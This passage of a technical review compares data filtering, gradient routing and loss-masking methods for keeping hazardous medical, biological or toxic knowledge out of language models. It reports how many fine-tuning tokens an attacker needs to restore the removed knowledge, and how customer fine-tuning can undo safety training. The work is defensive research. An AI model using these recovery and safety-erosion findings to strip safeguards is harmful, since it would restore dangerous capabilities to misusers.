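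Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish text it has trained on from text it has not. Toxicity is harder because a model will have seen the same words used harmlessly. This may also be why the document filter did badly, although they don't say so. It leaves medical words scattered through the remaining pages, which blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text. In a variant where the model only had to output a single refusal marker, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one, so at least some of its trouble came from the form of the task.

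This kind of control is coarse. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations to see what the models could distinguish. Filtered models separated medical from non-medical text nearly as well as unfiltered ones, but token-filtered models were substantially worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, even compared with the document-filtered model. A developer who filters all of virology could probably teach the model to refuse virology questions. It would be much harder to teach it to refuse questions about enhancing a virus but answer questions about storing a vaccine, because the model would barely distinguish the two. However, Rathi and Radford ran the subfield test only on 61-million-parameter models, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models in separating medical from non-medical text shrank with size.

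### Fine-tuning the medicine back in

To measure tamper resistance, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until its loss on held-out PubMed text matched that of the unfiltered model. They used the number of tokens this took as the measure of how much fine-tuning an attacker would need. They did the same to a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, RMU took the fewest training tokens to undo. Document filtering took 1.5 times as many as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. RMU had looked the strongest beforehand, with a medical loss three times that of token removal. Most of the damage disappeared within a few training steps, so a model's initial loss is a poor guide to how much retraining it can withstand.

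Token removal has an advantage of about 8.7 times over document filtering (13 divided by 1.5). The choice of unit explains only part of this advantage. Masking also acts on single tokens, but models trained with it needed only twice as much fine-tuning as models trained with document filtering. Models trained with removal needed more than four times as much as those trained with masking, so most of the gain came from also keeping the model from seeing the tokens as context.

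### An independent comparison

*DETER*, a later paper by two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, compared document and token filtering again. They used the same corpus, forget domain and model design, at sizes from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, but built their own filters. Their token filter removed the tokens it flagged. They were mainly interested in suppression, in which they filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step of gradient ascent (training with a negative loss weight) on the most medical of the removed documents. These extra steps added about 2% to the training compute.

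The table below shows the results at 1.03 billion parameters. The loss columns give the change from an unfiltered model. Task loss is the negative log-probability per token of the correct answer to a test question, so a higher number means the model knows less.

| Method | General text loss | General task loss | Biology task loss | Medical task loss | Fine-tuning tokens to parity | Relative to document filtering |
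|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million | 1.00 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.16 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.47 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

Token filtering removed far more medical knowledge than document filtering. Its +3.04 means that, on a geometric average, the model gave each token of a correct medical answer about 1/21 of the probability that the unfiltered model did. With document filtering, the fraction was a little over a quarter. But token filtering did more than twice as much damage to biology knowledge, at +1.01 compared with +0.44 for document filtering.

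For both filters, the medical damage is about three times the biology damage. But the two models sit at different points on their curves, so the similar ratios don't show that token filtering is only stronger than document filtering and no more selective. The first study's claim is that token filtering does less harm to biology *at the same medical loss*. Refuting it would require pushing document filtering until it also reached +3.04 on medicine, and then finding a biology loss of +1.01 or less.

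A constant three-to-one trade-off seems unlikely, because a document filter removes the most medical pages first. As the filter gets stricter, each further page it drops contains less medicine and more of everything else, so the model should lose more biology for the same reduction in medicine. *DETER* reports only one document filtering setting at each model size. The EPFL researchers varied the token filtering rate, but only at 113 million parameters. They had set that rate to match the general loss of the suppressed model, which made sense for their purpose but left the two filters unmatched.

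The general text loss in the table also makes document filtering look slightly better than it is. The researchers measured it on held-out pages that pass the document filter, the same kind of text the document-filtered model trained on. Some of those pages will contain stray medical phrases, which a token-filtered model is meant to predict poorly.

### Why one ratio is 8.7 and the other 2.16

Both studies found that token removal remains effective longer than document filtering, but their estimates of how much longer differ by a factor of four. Several differences between the studies could contribute, and nobody has rerun the experiments changing one at a time.

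The document filters differed in strictness. Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the best F1 score, while the EPFL researchers removed 20% of the corpus, enough to catch 99% of medical documents in their test set at a precision of 45%. The EPFL researchers calculate that their own best-F1 threshold would have left 15% of medical documents in the training data. If Rathi and Radford's filter missed a similar share, token removal would have a larger advantage over it than over the stricter EPFL filter. The token filtering rates are less likely to explain the difference in results. *DETER* filtered 15% and later 20% of tokens, well above its own best-F1 rate of 9.2%, which should have helped token filtering.

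Model size explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. In *DETER*, the advantage of token filtering grew from 1.26 at 113 million parameters to 1.50 at 521 million and 2.16 at 1.03 billion, although the filtering rate was also higher for the largest model. Extending that trend to 1.8 billion parameters gives an advantage between 2.5 and 3.

The attacks also differed. Rathi and Radford pretrained and attacked with AdamW, the most common optimiser, and list one learning rate for each model size. The EPFL researchers used a newer optimiser, Muon, for both pretraining and attack, and picked the fastest learning rate for each model and repetition. At 113 million parameters, a document-filtered model trained and attacked with Muon reached parity after 0.13 million tokens, compared with 0.27 million with AdamW. A well-tuned attack shortens all the times, but not necessarily equally. If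 a heavily filtered model needs an unusual learning rate, an attacker who doesn't look for it will make the model seem more resistant to attack than it is.

These attacks are also very short. Each fine-tuning step uses 40,960 tokens, so the document-filtered model in the table reached parity after about two and a half steps and the token-filtered one after five or six. If the document-filtered model had needed one more step, the ratio would have fallen from 2.16 to about 1.6.

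A model apparently doesn't learn medicine in two and a half steps. The EPFL researchers tested their filtered 521-million-parameter models on medical tasks once they predicted PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model's task loss was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than the gap of 1.37 before the attack. For the token-filtered model, the gap had shrunk only from 2.64 to 2.34. The first few steps most likely teach a model how journal articles are written. The unfiltered model never had that extra practice, so its loss on PubMed is easy to match.

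Both ratios therefore mainly reflect how quickly a model adapts to medical prose. This also resolves an apparent conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models still scored below the unfiltered baseline on biothreat questions after about 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues measured question-answering accuracy, which recovers much more slowly.

### When the training method matters more than the unit

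By the parity measure, filtering tokens instead of documents roughly doubled the effort an attacker needed at 1.03 billion parameters. Suppression, which kept the document as the unit and added gradient ascent, multiplied it by twenty and did less damage to biology knowledge than token filtering did. The advantage grew quickly with model size, from 3.05 at 113 million parameters to 13.53 at 521 million.

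A plausible reason is that filtering only keeps the model from learning medicine during pretraining. It does nothing to discourage the model from learning medicine later, and the model's knowledge of biology and scientific prose makes that easier. Gradient ascent trains the model against medical predictions throughout pretraining, while the ordinary training steps in between repair the damage to everything else.

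The unit made a much smaller difference within suppression. At 113 million parameters, suppressing whole documents gave a ratio of 3.05, while two versions that suppressed only medical tokens gave 2.43 and 2.94. Part of the reason is that the suppressed documents came from the most medical 5% of the corpus. About 71% of their tokens were medical, so choosing tokens one by one changed little.

A detail of the optimiser had a far larger effect than that. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and the EPFL researchers kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When they used shared averages instead, still at 113 million parameters and with the same documents, the increase in biology loss went from 0.57 to 25.60. The effort needed to reach parity hardly changed. A developer who compared document and token suppression using shared averages might have blamed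 the choice of unit for damage that the sharing caused.

The twentyfold figure has the same weakness as the other parity ratios. The EPFL researchers continued the attack on their largest model to about 16 million tokens and tracked its answers to medical questions. By the end, the suppressed model's medical task loss had fallen to that of the token-filtered model, and both losses were still above the document-filtered model's. Suppression made the model slower to adapt to medical text, but after the longer attack it had kept out no more medical knowledge than token filtering. Even the 2.09 million tokens that suppression withstood are only 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens, and all of these results come from a single pretraining run per model.

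The two methods can be combined. Token filtering would remove the medical phrases that survive in the remaining pages, so ordinary training would no longer teach what the suppression steps are meant to undo. The EPFL researchers suggest that this conflict may get worse in larger models, which have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives, but they left combining the methods for later work.

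## Labelling errors and the unit at which labels are made

A token filter needs a classifier trained on labelled tokens, which are much harder to get than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford used a language model's internal features to produce the labels. They measured how much worse a filter performs when labels are wrong, or when each label covers more than one token. Other researchers expect some labels to be wrong and change the training method so that the errors matter less.

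### From a model's internal features to token labels

The labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal representation of each token as a short list of active features from a large fixed set. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable topic. Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 features. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the description whether the feature was medical. Rathi and Radford then discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600.

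A token was labelled medical if at least two of the 600 features fired on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. One feature was not enough, because some respond to health in general and also fire on words from biochemistry. A token next to a medical one was then labelled medical too if any of the 600 features was active on it at all, and this step repeated until no more labels changed. This was meant to label whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", not just the last word. Rathi and Radford chose the thresholds mostly by looking at the output, and acknowledge that the labels still contain systematic mistakes.

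Running a nine-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled 128,000 documents and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens from them. The classifier needs the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security, and the words that show which is meant may come later in the sentence. They therefore trained one small language model to read left to right and another to read right to left, joined the two models' representations of each token, and fitted a linear classifier to the result.

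The classifier built on two 61-million-parameter models reached an F1 score of 0.880 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, the 395-million-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues had used for documents. The final version, built on 224-million-parameter models, reached 0.894. When the researchers set each classifier to filter out exactly 20% of tokens, the more accurate ones also gave a better trade-off between loss on medical text and loss on other text.

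### Why the F1 scores for tokens and documents are not comparable

Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the documents and the autoencoder labelled the tokens, so each classifier's score measures agreement with a different set of imperfect labels. The document classifier's score of 0.941 is therefore not enough to show that documents are the better unit. Similarly, the token classifier's 11% error rate includes any tokens that the classifier got right and the autoencoder got wrong.

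The scores also measure different things. The document classifier is scored as correct when it flags a medical page, even if much of the page isn't medical. Only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so its token-level precision would be about 50%. Even if it caught every medical token in the corpus, its token-level F1 could not exceed 0.67. The way to compare the two filters is to train models on the text each one leaves, as Rathi and Radford did when they plotted medical loss against biology loss.

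### How much wrong labels weaken a filter

To imitate a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford flipped each of its labels with a fixed probability r and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. Since the classifier was right 89% of the time to begin with, the new error rate is

error = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r

and flipping one label in ten raises it from 11% to about 19%. The first extra errors did the most damage. A small increase from a low error rate made the filter much less effective, while further errors in an already poor classifier changed little. So better labels help most when the classifier is already good.

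A developer can also lower the classifier's threshold, which removes more harmless tokens along with the medical ones. Rathi and Radford argue that large models can still learn biology from the remaining text because they need fewer examples. They trained models at several thresholds using loss masking. At large enough scale, stricter filtering brought the models closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text, but it also hurt performance in all areas.

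Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can filter well if the developer has enough compute. Their experiment is weaker support for this than it seems, because it varied the threshold of their best classifier. A bad classifier may score some medical tokens lower than most harmless ones, and any threshold that removed those medical tokens would also remove most of the harmless ones.

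The harm from a labelling error also depends on how the developer uses the label. *DETER* notes that a false positive in filtering only deprives the model of some useful text, while one in suppression also trains the model against that text. The model trains normally on medical documents that the classifier misses, so suppression can counteract them only if its effect generalises beyond the labelled documents.

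### Training a token classifier on coarser labels

A sparse autoencoder may not have specific enough features for a hazardous subject. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained token classifiers on inherited labels, where each token took the label Claude Sonnet 4 had given to its whole sentence or document. These classifiers agreed with the autoencoder's labels only slightly less often than a classifier trained on token labels. They were also slightly worse as filters, and they fell further behind as the models grew.

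Given enough documents, a classifier trained on document labels can learn distinctions between tokens that no annotator made, even though a document's label is wrong for many of its tokens. The errors probably cancel out. "However" appears in medical and non-medical documents alike, so it isn't evidence for either label, while "catheter" nearly always comes with a medical label. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit of token filtering using only document labels, at least in a subject with its own vocabulary. This would probably work less well for a subject whose dangerous passages use the same words as its harmless ones.

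Rathi and Radford also tested whether a strong classifier could improve on the labels of a weak one. They built weak classifiers on 13-million-parameter models, used them to label half of the training set, and trained the strong 224-million-parameter classifier on those labels. The strong classifier outperformed its weak teacher on tokens but was consistently worse on documents.

Rathi and Radford do not explain the difference, but the number of labels may partly explain it. Their data had about 64 token labels per document on average and only one document label, so a weak teacher's mistakes have less chance to average out when it labels whole documents. The result matters for frontier developers because Rathi and Radford's annotators were far more capable than the models they trained, and a company training the most capable model in the world has no annotator that exceeds its model in this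 way.

### Sending hazardous text to parameters that are later deleted

The model learns from any text that a filter misses, because that text stays in the ordinary training data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes controlling which of the model's parameters learn from which text. The developer trains a designated part of the network on text from the domain to be forgotten, then deletes that part.

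One objection to routing is that a developer with good enough labels could use them to filter the data instead. The proposed answer is an effect called absorption. Once the designated part of the model can predict labelled hazardous text, it also helps to predict similar unlabelled text. This reduces the model's errors on that text, so training pushes the other parameters less strongly to learn the same material.

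Their experiments suggest that a few crude labels can affect more than the tokens they mark. In one model, they routed what it learned from predicting the token "California" to only one dimension of its internal representation. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed learning from 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to a designated part of the model wherever those tokens occurred. They then deleted that part, repaired the model with brief training on ordinary text and retrained it on two examples from WMDP's forget-domain papers.

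The model's loss on those papers was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement reduced the 0.182 increase only to 0.171, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in the papers. But retraining on two examples is a very mild attack. The repair was also necessary, because deletion alone had raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.94.

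*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced an improved version, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). In every layer, it reserves a few attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) and a few neurons for the forget domain. The developer divides the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Reserved parameters | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
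| Labelled as forget domain | Learn | Take part in the prediction but do not learn |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Learn | Learn |
| Labelled as retain domain | Switched off | Learn |

The weighted loss in the first section gave each piece of text one weight w, but here each piece has two, one for each set of parameters. Text labelled as forget-domain has a weight of 1 for the reserved parameters and 0 for the others, whereas filtering would set both to 0. The developer switches the reserved parameters off for some of the retain text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

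Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the network's activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. This also disturbed learning in earlier layers. SGTM instead calculates all the gradients as usual and then discards the ones for parameters that should not learn.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish as the forget domain. They applied both labels and interventions to whole stories. Since they knew the language of every story, they could treat a chosen share of the Spanish stories as unlabelled.

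Filtering became less effective as soon as a few Spanish stories slipped through. As the share of missing labels rose, the model's loss on Spanish fell more slowly with SGTM than with filtering, and it stayed higher at every error rate above zero. The researchers also mislabelled some English stories as Spanish and tested many combinations of the two kinds of error. Filtering matched SGTM at removing Spanish only when it caught all the Spanish text, but SGTM did worse on English in most combinations. With 1% of the Spanish labels missing, SGTM's final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of training.

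Shilov and colleagues express the Spanish ability left after deletion as the amount of Spanish text that would give an ordinary model the same ability. When 20% of the Spanish labels were missing, about 144 million Spanish tokens went through normal training. After deletion, the SGTM model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the 144 million. Shilov and colleagues call this percentage leakage, and for filtering it is 100% by definition. To do as well as SGTM did with labels for 80% of the 718 million Spanish tokens, a filter would have had to catch about 99.87% of them.

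Leakage in Shilov and colleagues' 64-million-parameter model stayed at 2% or less with up to 40% of the labels missing, and it was higher in their smaller models. Nardo (2025) argues in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that a model has no need to store hazardous facts twice if a designated part already holds them. A commenter objected that gradients flowing back through the designated part would teach the same facts to the layers before it. Given the low leakage, this effect must have been small in Shilov and colleagues' models, but those models are tiny by current standards.

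### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Spanish and English are easy to tell apart, so Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. Wikipedia's own topic classifier assigned one category to each article, and the biology articles contained 3.7% of the tokens. Articles in other categories also contain some biology, so the researchers did not need to add labelling errors artificially. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

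The table gives each model's loss as a change in effective compute. −95% means the model predicts the text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −95% | −7% | +10% |
| Strict filter | −96% | −67% | +15% |
| SGTM | −99% | −38% | −5% |

SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did less damage to knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. The weak filter did far less damage than either. But when Shilov and colleagues compared the models throughout training, SGTM had the highest biology loss at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects.

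SGTM's 5% loss of effective compute on general knowledge is measured against an unfiltered model. A developer deciding between SGTM and filtering would lose more by choosing SGTM, because the filtered models used the freed training steps on other articles and improved. SGTM's effective compute on general knowledge is about 14% lower than the weak filter's (0.95 divided by 1.10).

SGTM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. Returning to the unfiltered model's biology loss took 92 million biology tokens for SGTM and the strict filter, 85 million for the weak filter and 13 million for the unlearning method RMU. The researchers also fine-tuned a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early so that its general loss matched SGTM's. The SGTM model relearned biology faster than this model at first and then at the same pace, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of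 the knowledge only superficially.

### Random and systematic errors

The hidden Spanish labels were a random sample, so the stories without labels closely resembled those with them. The label flips in Rathi and Radford's experiment were random too. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a hazardous procedure written in forum slang when the training examples were all journal articles. Absorption depends on the missed text being similar enough to the labelled text to use the same parameters, so systematic errors are a harder test than random ones. The Wikipedia experiment comes closer to this harder test because its labelling errors were natural.

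In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, GRAM, which adds a small removable module for each hazardous subject, on models of up to 5 billion parameters. They still regard filtering as the gold standard for removal when all the data is accurately labelled. When they withheld half the labels, the GRAM model with its modules removed predicted forget-domain text as well as an unfiltered model that was 60% of the way through training. The filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model that was 85% of the way through. GRAM is clearly better here, but a model 60% of the way through training has learned a good deal.

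Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question in their blog post on the work. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) examines systematic blind spots in reinforcement learning.

### Smaller units or more tolerance for errors

None of these studies compares gradient routing with a token filter, although some of the errors that SGTM tolerates arise only because whole documents are labelled. For example, a paragraph of biology in an article about medicine is mislabelled because the article has a single label. If most of the hazardous text is of this kind and a classifier can recognise it, labelling smaller units addresses the problem more directly. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that document labels are enough to train such a classifier.

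Tolerance for wrong labels is more useful when the classifier misses hazardous text whatever unit it labels. This could happen when a subject is too new or varied for anyone to have collected good examples, or when the available annotators don't understand it well. In the Spanish experiment, SGTM had a large advantage when labels covered 80% of the forget domain and none when they covered all of it. A developer could also combine the two approaches, since Cloud and colleagues routed individual tokens.

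The main argument for filtering is its simplicity, since it doesn't change the training program. Gradient routing adds reserved parameters and several new settings, and Cloud and colleagues found the results sensitive to those settings. Roland and colleagues concede that frontier developers may prefer to avoid this complexity.

Filtering also leaves nothing in the weights to delete, except what the model learned from text the filter missed. A model trained with gradient routing contains the hazardous knowledge until the developer removes it, so anyone who steals the weights before then gets that knowledge.

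Some developers might still want to offer the full model to vetted biologists. SGTM's standard settings serve this purpose poorly, because even before deletion the model's effective compute on biology was 85% below the unfiltered model's. Looser settings reduced that gap to 30%, but with those settings the gap after deletion was 88%, so the public version would have more biology knowledge than a filtered model. Roland and colleagues designed GRAM for this use, and its performance on retained subjects stayed close to the unfiltered model's. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not tested it at frontier scale or applied it to any Claude model.

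## Keeping harmful text in the input while masking its loss

A model trained on little abusive text tends to be bad at recognising it. This is a problem for a chatbot with abusive users, and a bigger one for a model that moderates comments. Labelling abusive text more accurately doesn't help if a filter then removes it, because the model still can't learn from those examples. Loss masking might help, because it keeps the abusive text in the input without training the model to produce it.

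Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, turned this idea into a method called Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG). A classifier scores each sentence for risk, and every token inherits its sentence's label. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss and high-risk tokens get a substitute, f:

loss = −Σ (low-risk tokens) log p(x_t | earlier tokens) − Σ (high-risk tokens) f(x_t | earlier tokens)

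The function f can be anything that does not encourage the model to produce the token. Masked SLUNG sets it to 0, which is ordinary loss masking. Unlikelihood SLUNG sets it to log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave the risky token. The penalty, −log(1 − p), is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only 0.01 when p is 0.01, so minimizing the loss makes the token improbable.

Both versions leave the high-risk sentence in the context. Suppose an insult in a forum thread comes just before the reply "Please don't speak to people like that". The model trains on the reply, which is easier to predict if the model represents the previous sentence as an insult. The model can therefore learn to understand toxic text from the harmless text that follows it.

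### Toxic Reddit comments

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. They started from a copy saved near the end of pretraining and repeated training on the last 4 billion tokens, but replaced some of the documents with Reddit documents that had failed the developers' toxicity filter. The Reddit documents made up about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total.

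Even in these rejected documents, only 16% of the tokens were in sentences that the classifier scored as definitely toxic, and 46% were in sentences it scored as harmless. The table shows each model's perplexity on the three kinds of sentence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a lower number means better prediction.

| Model | Harmless (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
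|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Toxic sentences dropped | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Everything kept | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | No loss | No loss | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

The researchers measured how readily the models wrote toxic text by having them continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the continuations with an automated toxicity rater. To test how well the models recognized toxic text, they trained a linear classifier on each model's internal representations and measured how well it separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

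The model trained normally on everything wrote significantly more toxic text than the others. The original OLMo wrote the least but was the worst at recognising toxic comments. Dropping the toxic sentences and keeping the rest of each document did not improve recognition. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better than the model trained on everything and wrote much less toxic text. The advantage remained after the researchers fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions.

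The original OLMo's training data excludes these documents entirely, while the second model's excludes only their toxic sentences. Removing only the toxic sentences improved the prediction of harmless Reddit text but not recognition. Recognition improved only when the toxic sentences stayed in the context, so keeping them there mattered more in this case than the choice between document and sentence filtering.

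The linear classifier shows that a model's representations contain information about toxicity, but not that the model would use it, for example by responding sensibly to an abusive user. Masking also did not stop toxic output entirely. In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, more toxic data made models trained with masking write somewhat more toxic text, although the increase was much smaller than with ordinary training.

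### Why false positives hurt unlikelihood loss more

The model predicted harmless Reddit text less well after training with unlikelihood loss than with masking, with a perplexity of 17.91 compared with 17.14. Training on Reddit with the toxic sentences masked had lowered perplexity by 1.64 from the original OLMo's level, and using unlikelihood loss instead erased nearly half of that improvement, even though it was applied to only 34 million tokens while masking was applied to 115 million. Wang and colleagues had limited unlikelihood loss to the definitely toxic sentences because penalising the possibly toxic ones as well slightly degraded the model. The methods hardly differed on OLMo's usual kind of training text.

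Unlikelihood loss, like suppression, trains the model against good text when that text is wrongly flagged as harmful. Sentence labels make such mistakes unavoidable, because even a correctly labeled toxic sentence is mostly ordinary words.

The form of the penalty makes this worse. A model computes a raw score for each possible next token and then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the unlikelihood loss pushes a flagged token's raw score down in proportion to the token's probability, p. In a flagged sentence, the word "of" after "instead" might have a probability of 0.8 and a rare slur a probability of 0.001, so "of" would be pushed down 800 times harder. The gradient ascent in *DETER* has a different weakness, which is that it keeps pushing at nearly full strength however improbable the token has become.

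### Facts about authors the model does not name

Wang and colleagues also tested SLUNG on a dataset of questions and answers about fictitious authors. They had copyright in mind, because a developer might want a model to know about a work without reproducing its protected parts. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers and labelled only the authors' names as high-risk.

After ordinary fine-tuning, 34.3% of the model's responses contained an author's name, compared with 4.1% with masking and 1.5% with unlikelihood loss. The models trained with these two methods usually wrote "she" or "he" instead. The model answered 3.5% of the questions fully correctly before any fine-tuning and 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. With masking it answered 20.8% fully correctly, about a quarter fewer than after ordinary fine-tuning, and with unlikelihood loss it answered 22.3%.

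Unlikelihood loss did no worse than masking here. The labels covered exactly the names, so the loss never penalized an ordinary word by mistake, which fits the explanation for its poor result on Reddit.

The models learned facts about names they were never trained to write. This would suit a developer who objects only to the output, such as an insult or a protected name. It is a drawback when the knowledge itself is dangerous. Consistent with this, masking the loss on medical tokens gave less protection against fine-tuning than removing the tokens.

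### Masking unsafe tokens in fine-tuning data

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. This can undo the model's safety training, sometimes even when the data looks harmless. The usual defence is to drop suspicious instruction-response pairs. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead propose TOSS, a method that masks the loss on individual response tokens.

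Fine-tuning shifted the model's predictions toward unsafe behaviour most in the first few tokens of a response, where the model began to comply instead of refusing. Masking the loss on the first five tokens of every training response made the model safer but less useful, because the model also learns the customer's task from those tokens. Some later tokens showed large shifts too, so masking only a fixed number of opening tokens was too crude.

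TOSS scores each token with two reference models. Li and colleagues fine-tune one on harmful instructions and responses, which makes it a safety-degraded model, and the other on good examples of the task. A token's score is

score = log p(token | safety-degraded model) − log p(token | utility-oriented model)

A token with probability 0.5 under the first model and 0.05 under the second scores log 10, or about 2.3. TOSS ranks all response tokens in the dataset together and masks the top 10%.

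The main test used 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of a model fine-tuned on all of these examples, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SEAL is an example-level method that trains a ranker and drops the examples it ranks worst. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful instructions, and SlimOrca measures usefulness on the customer's task.

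| Method | Unit | Anthropic safety prompts | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | Token | 52.50% | 65.03% | 47.97% |
| SEAL | Whole example | 58.20% | 68.83% | 57.41% |
| TOSS | Token | 88.82% | 87.54% | 68.37% |

TOSS did much better than SEAL on both safety and usefulness. But win rates against an unsafe model don't measure how often the winner still gives a harmful answer. A model trained with random token masking also won 65% of the HEx-PHI comparisons, nearly as many as SEAL, so only the larger margins in that column are informative.

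The discard ratio may have put SEAL at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues set it to 10% for all methods, but nearly 20% of the examples were harmful. Even with a perfect ranking, a method that drops 10% of the examples leaves about half of the harmful ones in the data. TOSS can spread its masking over all the harmful examples. Li and colleagues also tried other ratios, and TOSS did better at each one, so the ratio is less likely to explain the whole gap.

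SEAL and TOSS also use different scores, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. For a more direct test, Li and colleagues averaged the TOSS scores over each example and dropped the highest-scoring examples. Dropping examples did substantially worse than masking tokens. Averaging may be part of the reason, since a few dangerous tokens barely raise the average score of a long response.

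Another variant masked the same share of tokens in every example, and safety again fell substantially. Harmful examples contain many more unsafe tokens, and TOSS works partly because it can mask much more of their text. Some of its advantage therefore comes from identifying harmful examples, which is also the aim of methods that drop whole examples.

The safety scores also may not account for all of the gain in usefulness. In *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) weren't trying to improve safety. They masked tokens that were irrelevant to the task or that the model could already predict, and improved performance by up to 13.7%.

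TOSS also depends heavily on its safety-degraded model. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, TOSS had a win rate of about 70% on HEx-PHI when the safety-degraded model was trained on 1,300 harmful examples. The rate fell to 56% with 1,000 examples and to 44% with 500, which is worse than not masking. A variant, TOSS-Pro, reduces this dependence by finding the examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens and training the safety-degraded model on them too. After two rounds, it reached about 74% from all three starting sizes.

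### Dropping whole examples from harmless data

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) improved on earlier example-level methods, including SEAL. They studied fine-tuning on customer data that contains few or no harmful requests. The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones but had become more willing to comply with both.

DataShield looks for the training examples that contribute most to this change. Zhang and colleagues take 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, and compute the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two responses. This difference gives a direction that corresponds to compliance. They score each training example by how far its response would move the model in that direction, then drop the highest-scoring 20%.

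The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 5.9% of HEx-PHI prompts. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, raised the rate to 14.8%, but only to 6.2% when DataShield removed a fifth of the data. With another dataset, Dolly, removing the same share lowered the rate from 70.7% to 40.7%, so most of the increase from fine-tuning remained.

The riskiest examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers. One was a question about the model's views on parenting, answered with a rambling but innocent essay. It is hard to say which of the essay's tokens to mask, so the whole example may be the natural unit of intervention. But dropping these examples could make the model worse at brainstorming and general questions. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the model's usefulness after filtering.

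The results for TOSS and DataShield are not directly comparable, although both papers use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HEx-PHI and SEAL. The main TOSS test included thousands of harmful examples, while DataShield used ordinary data. TOSS reports win rates against another model, while DataShield reports the share of answers that a safety classifier classified as harmful. Zhang and colleagues also updated more parts of the model and used a learning rate ten times higher.

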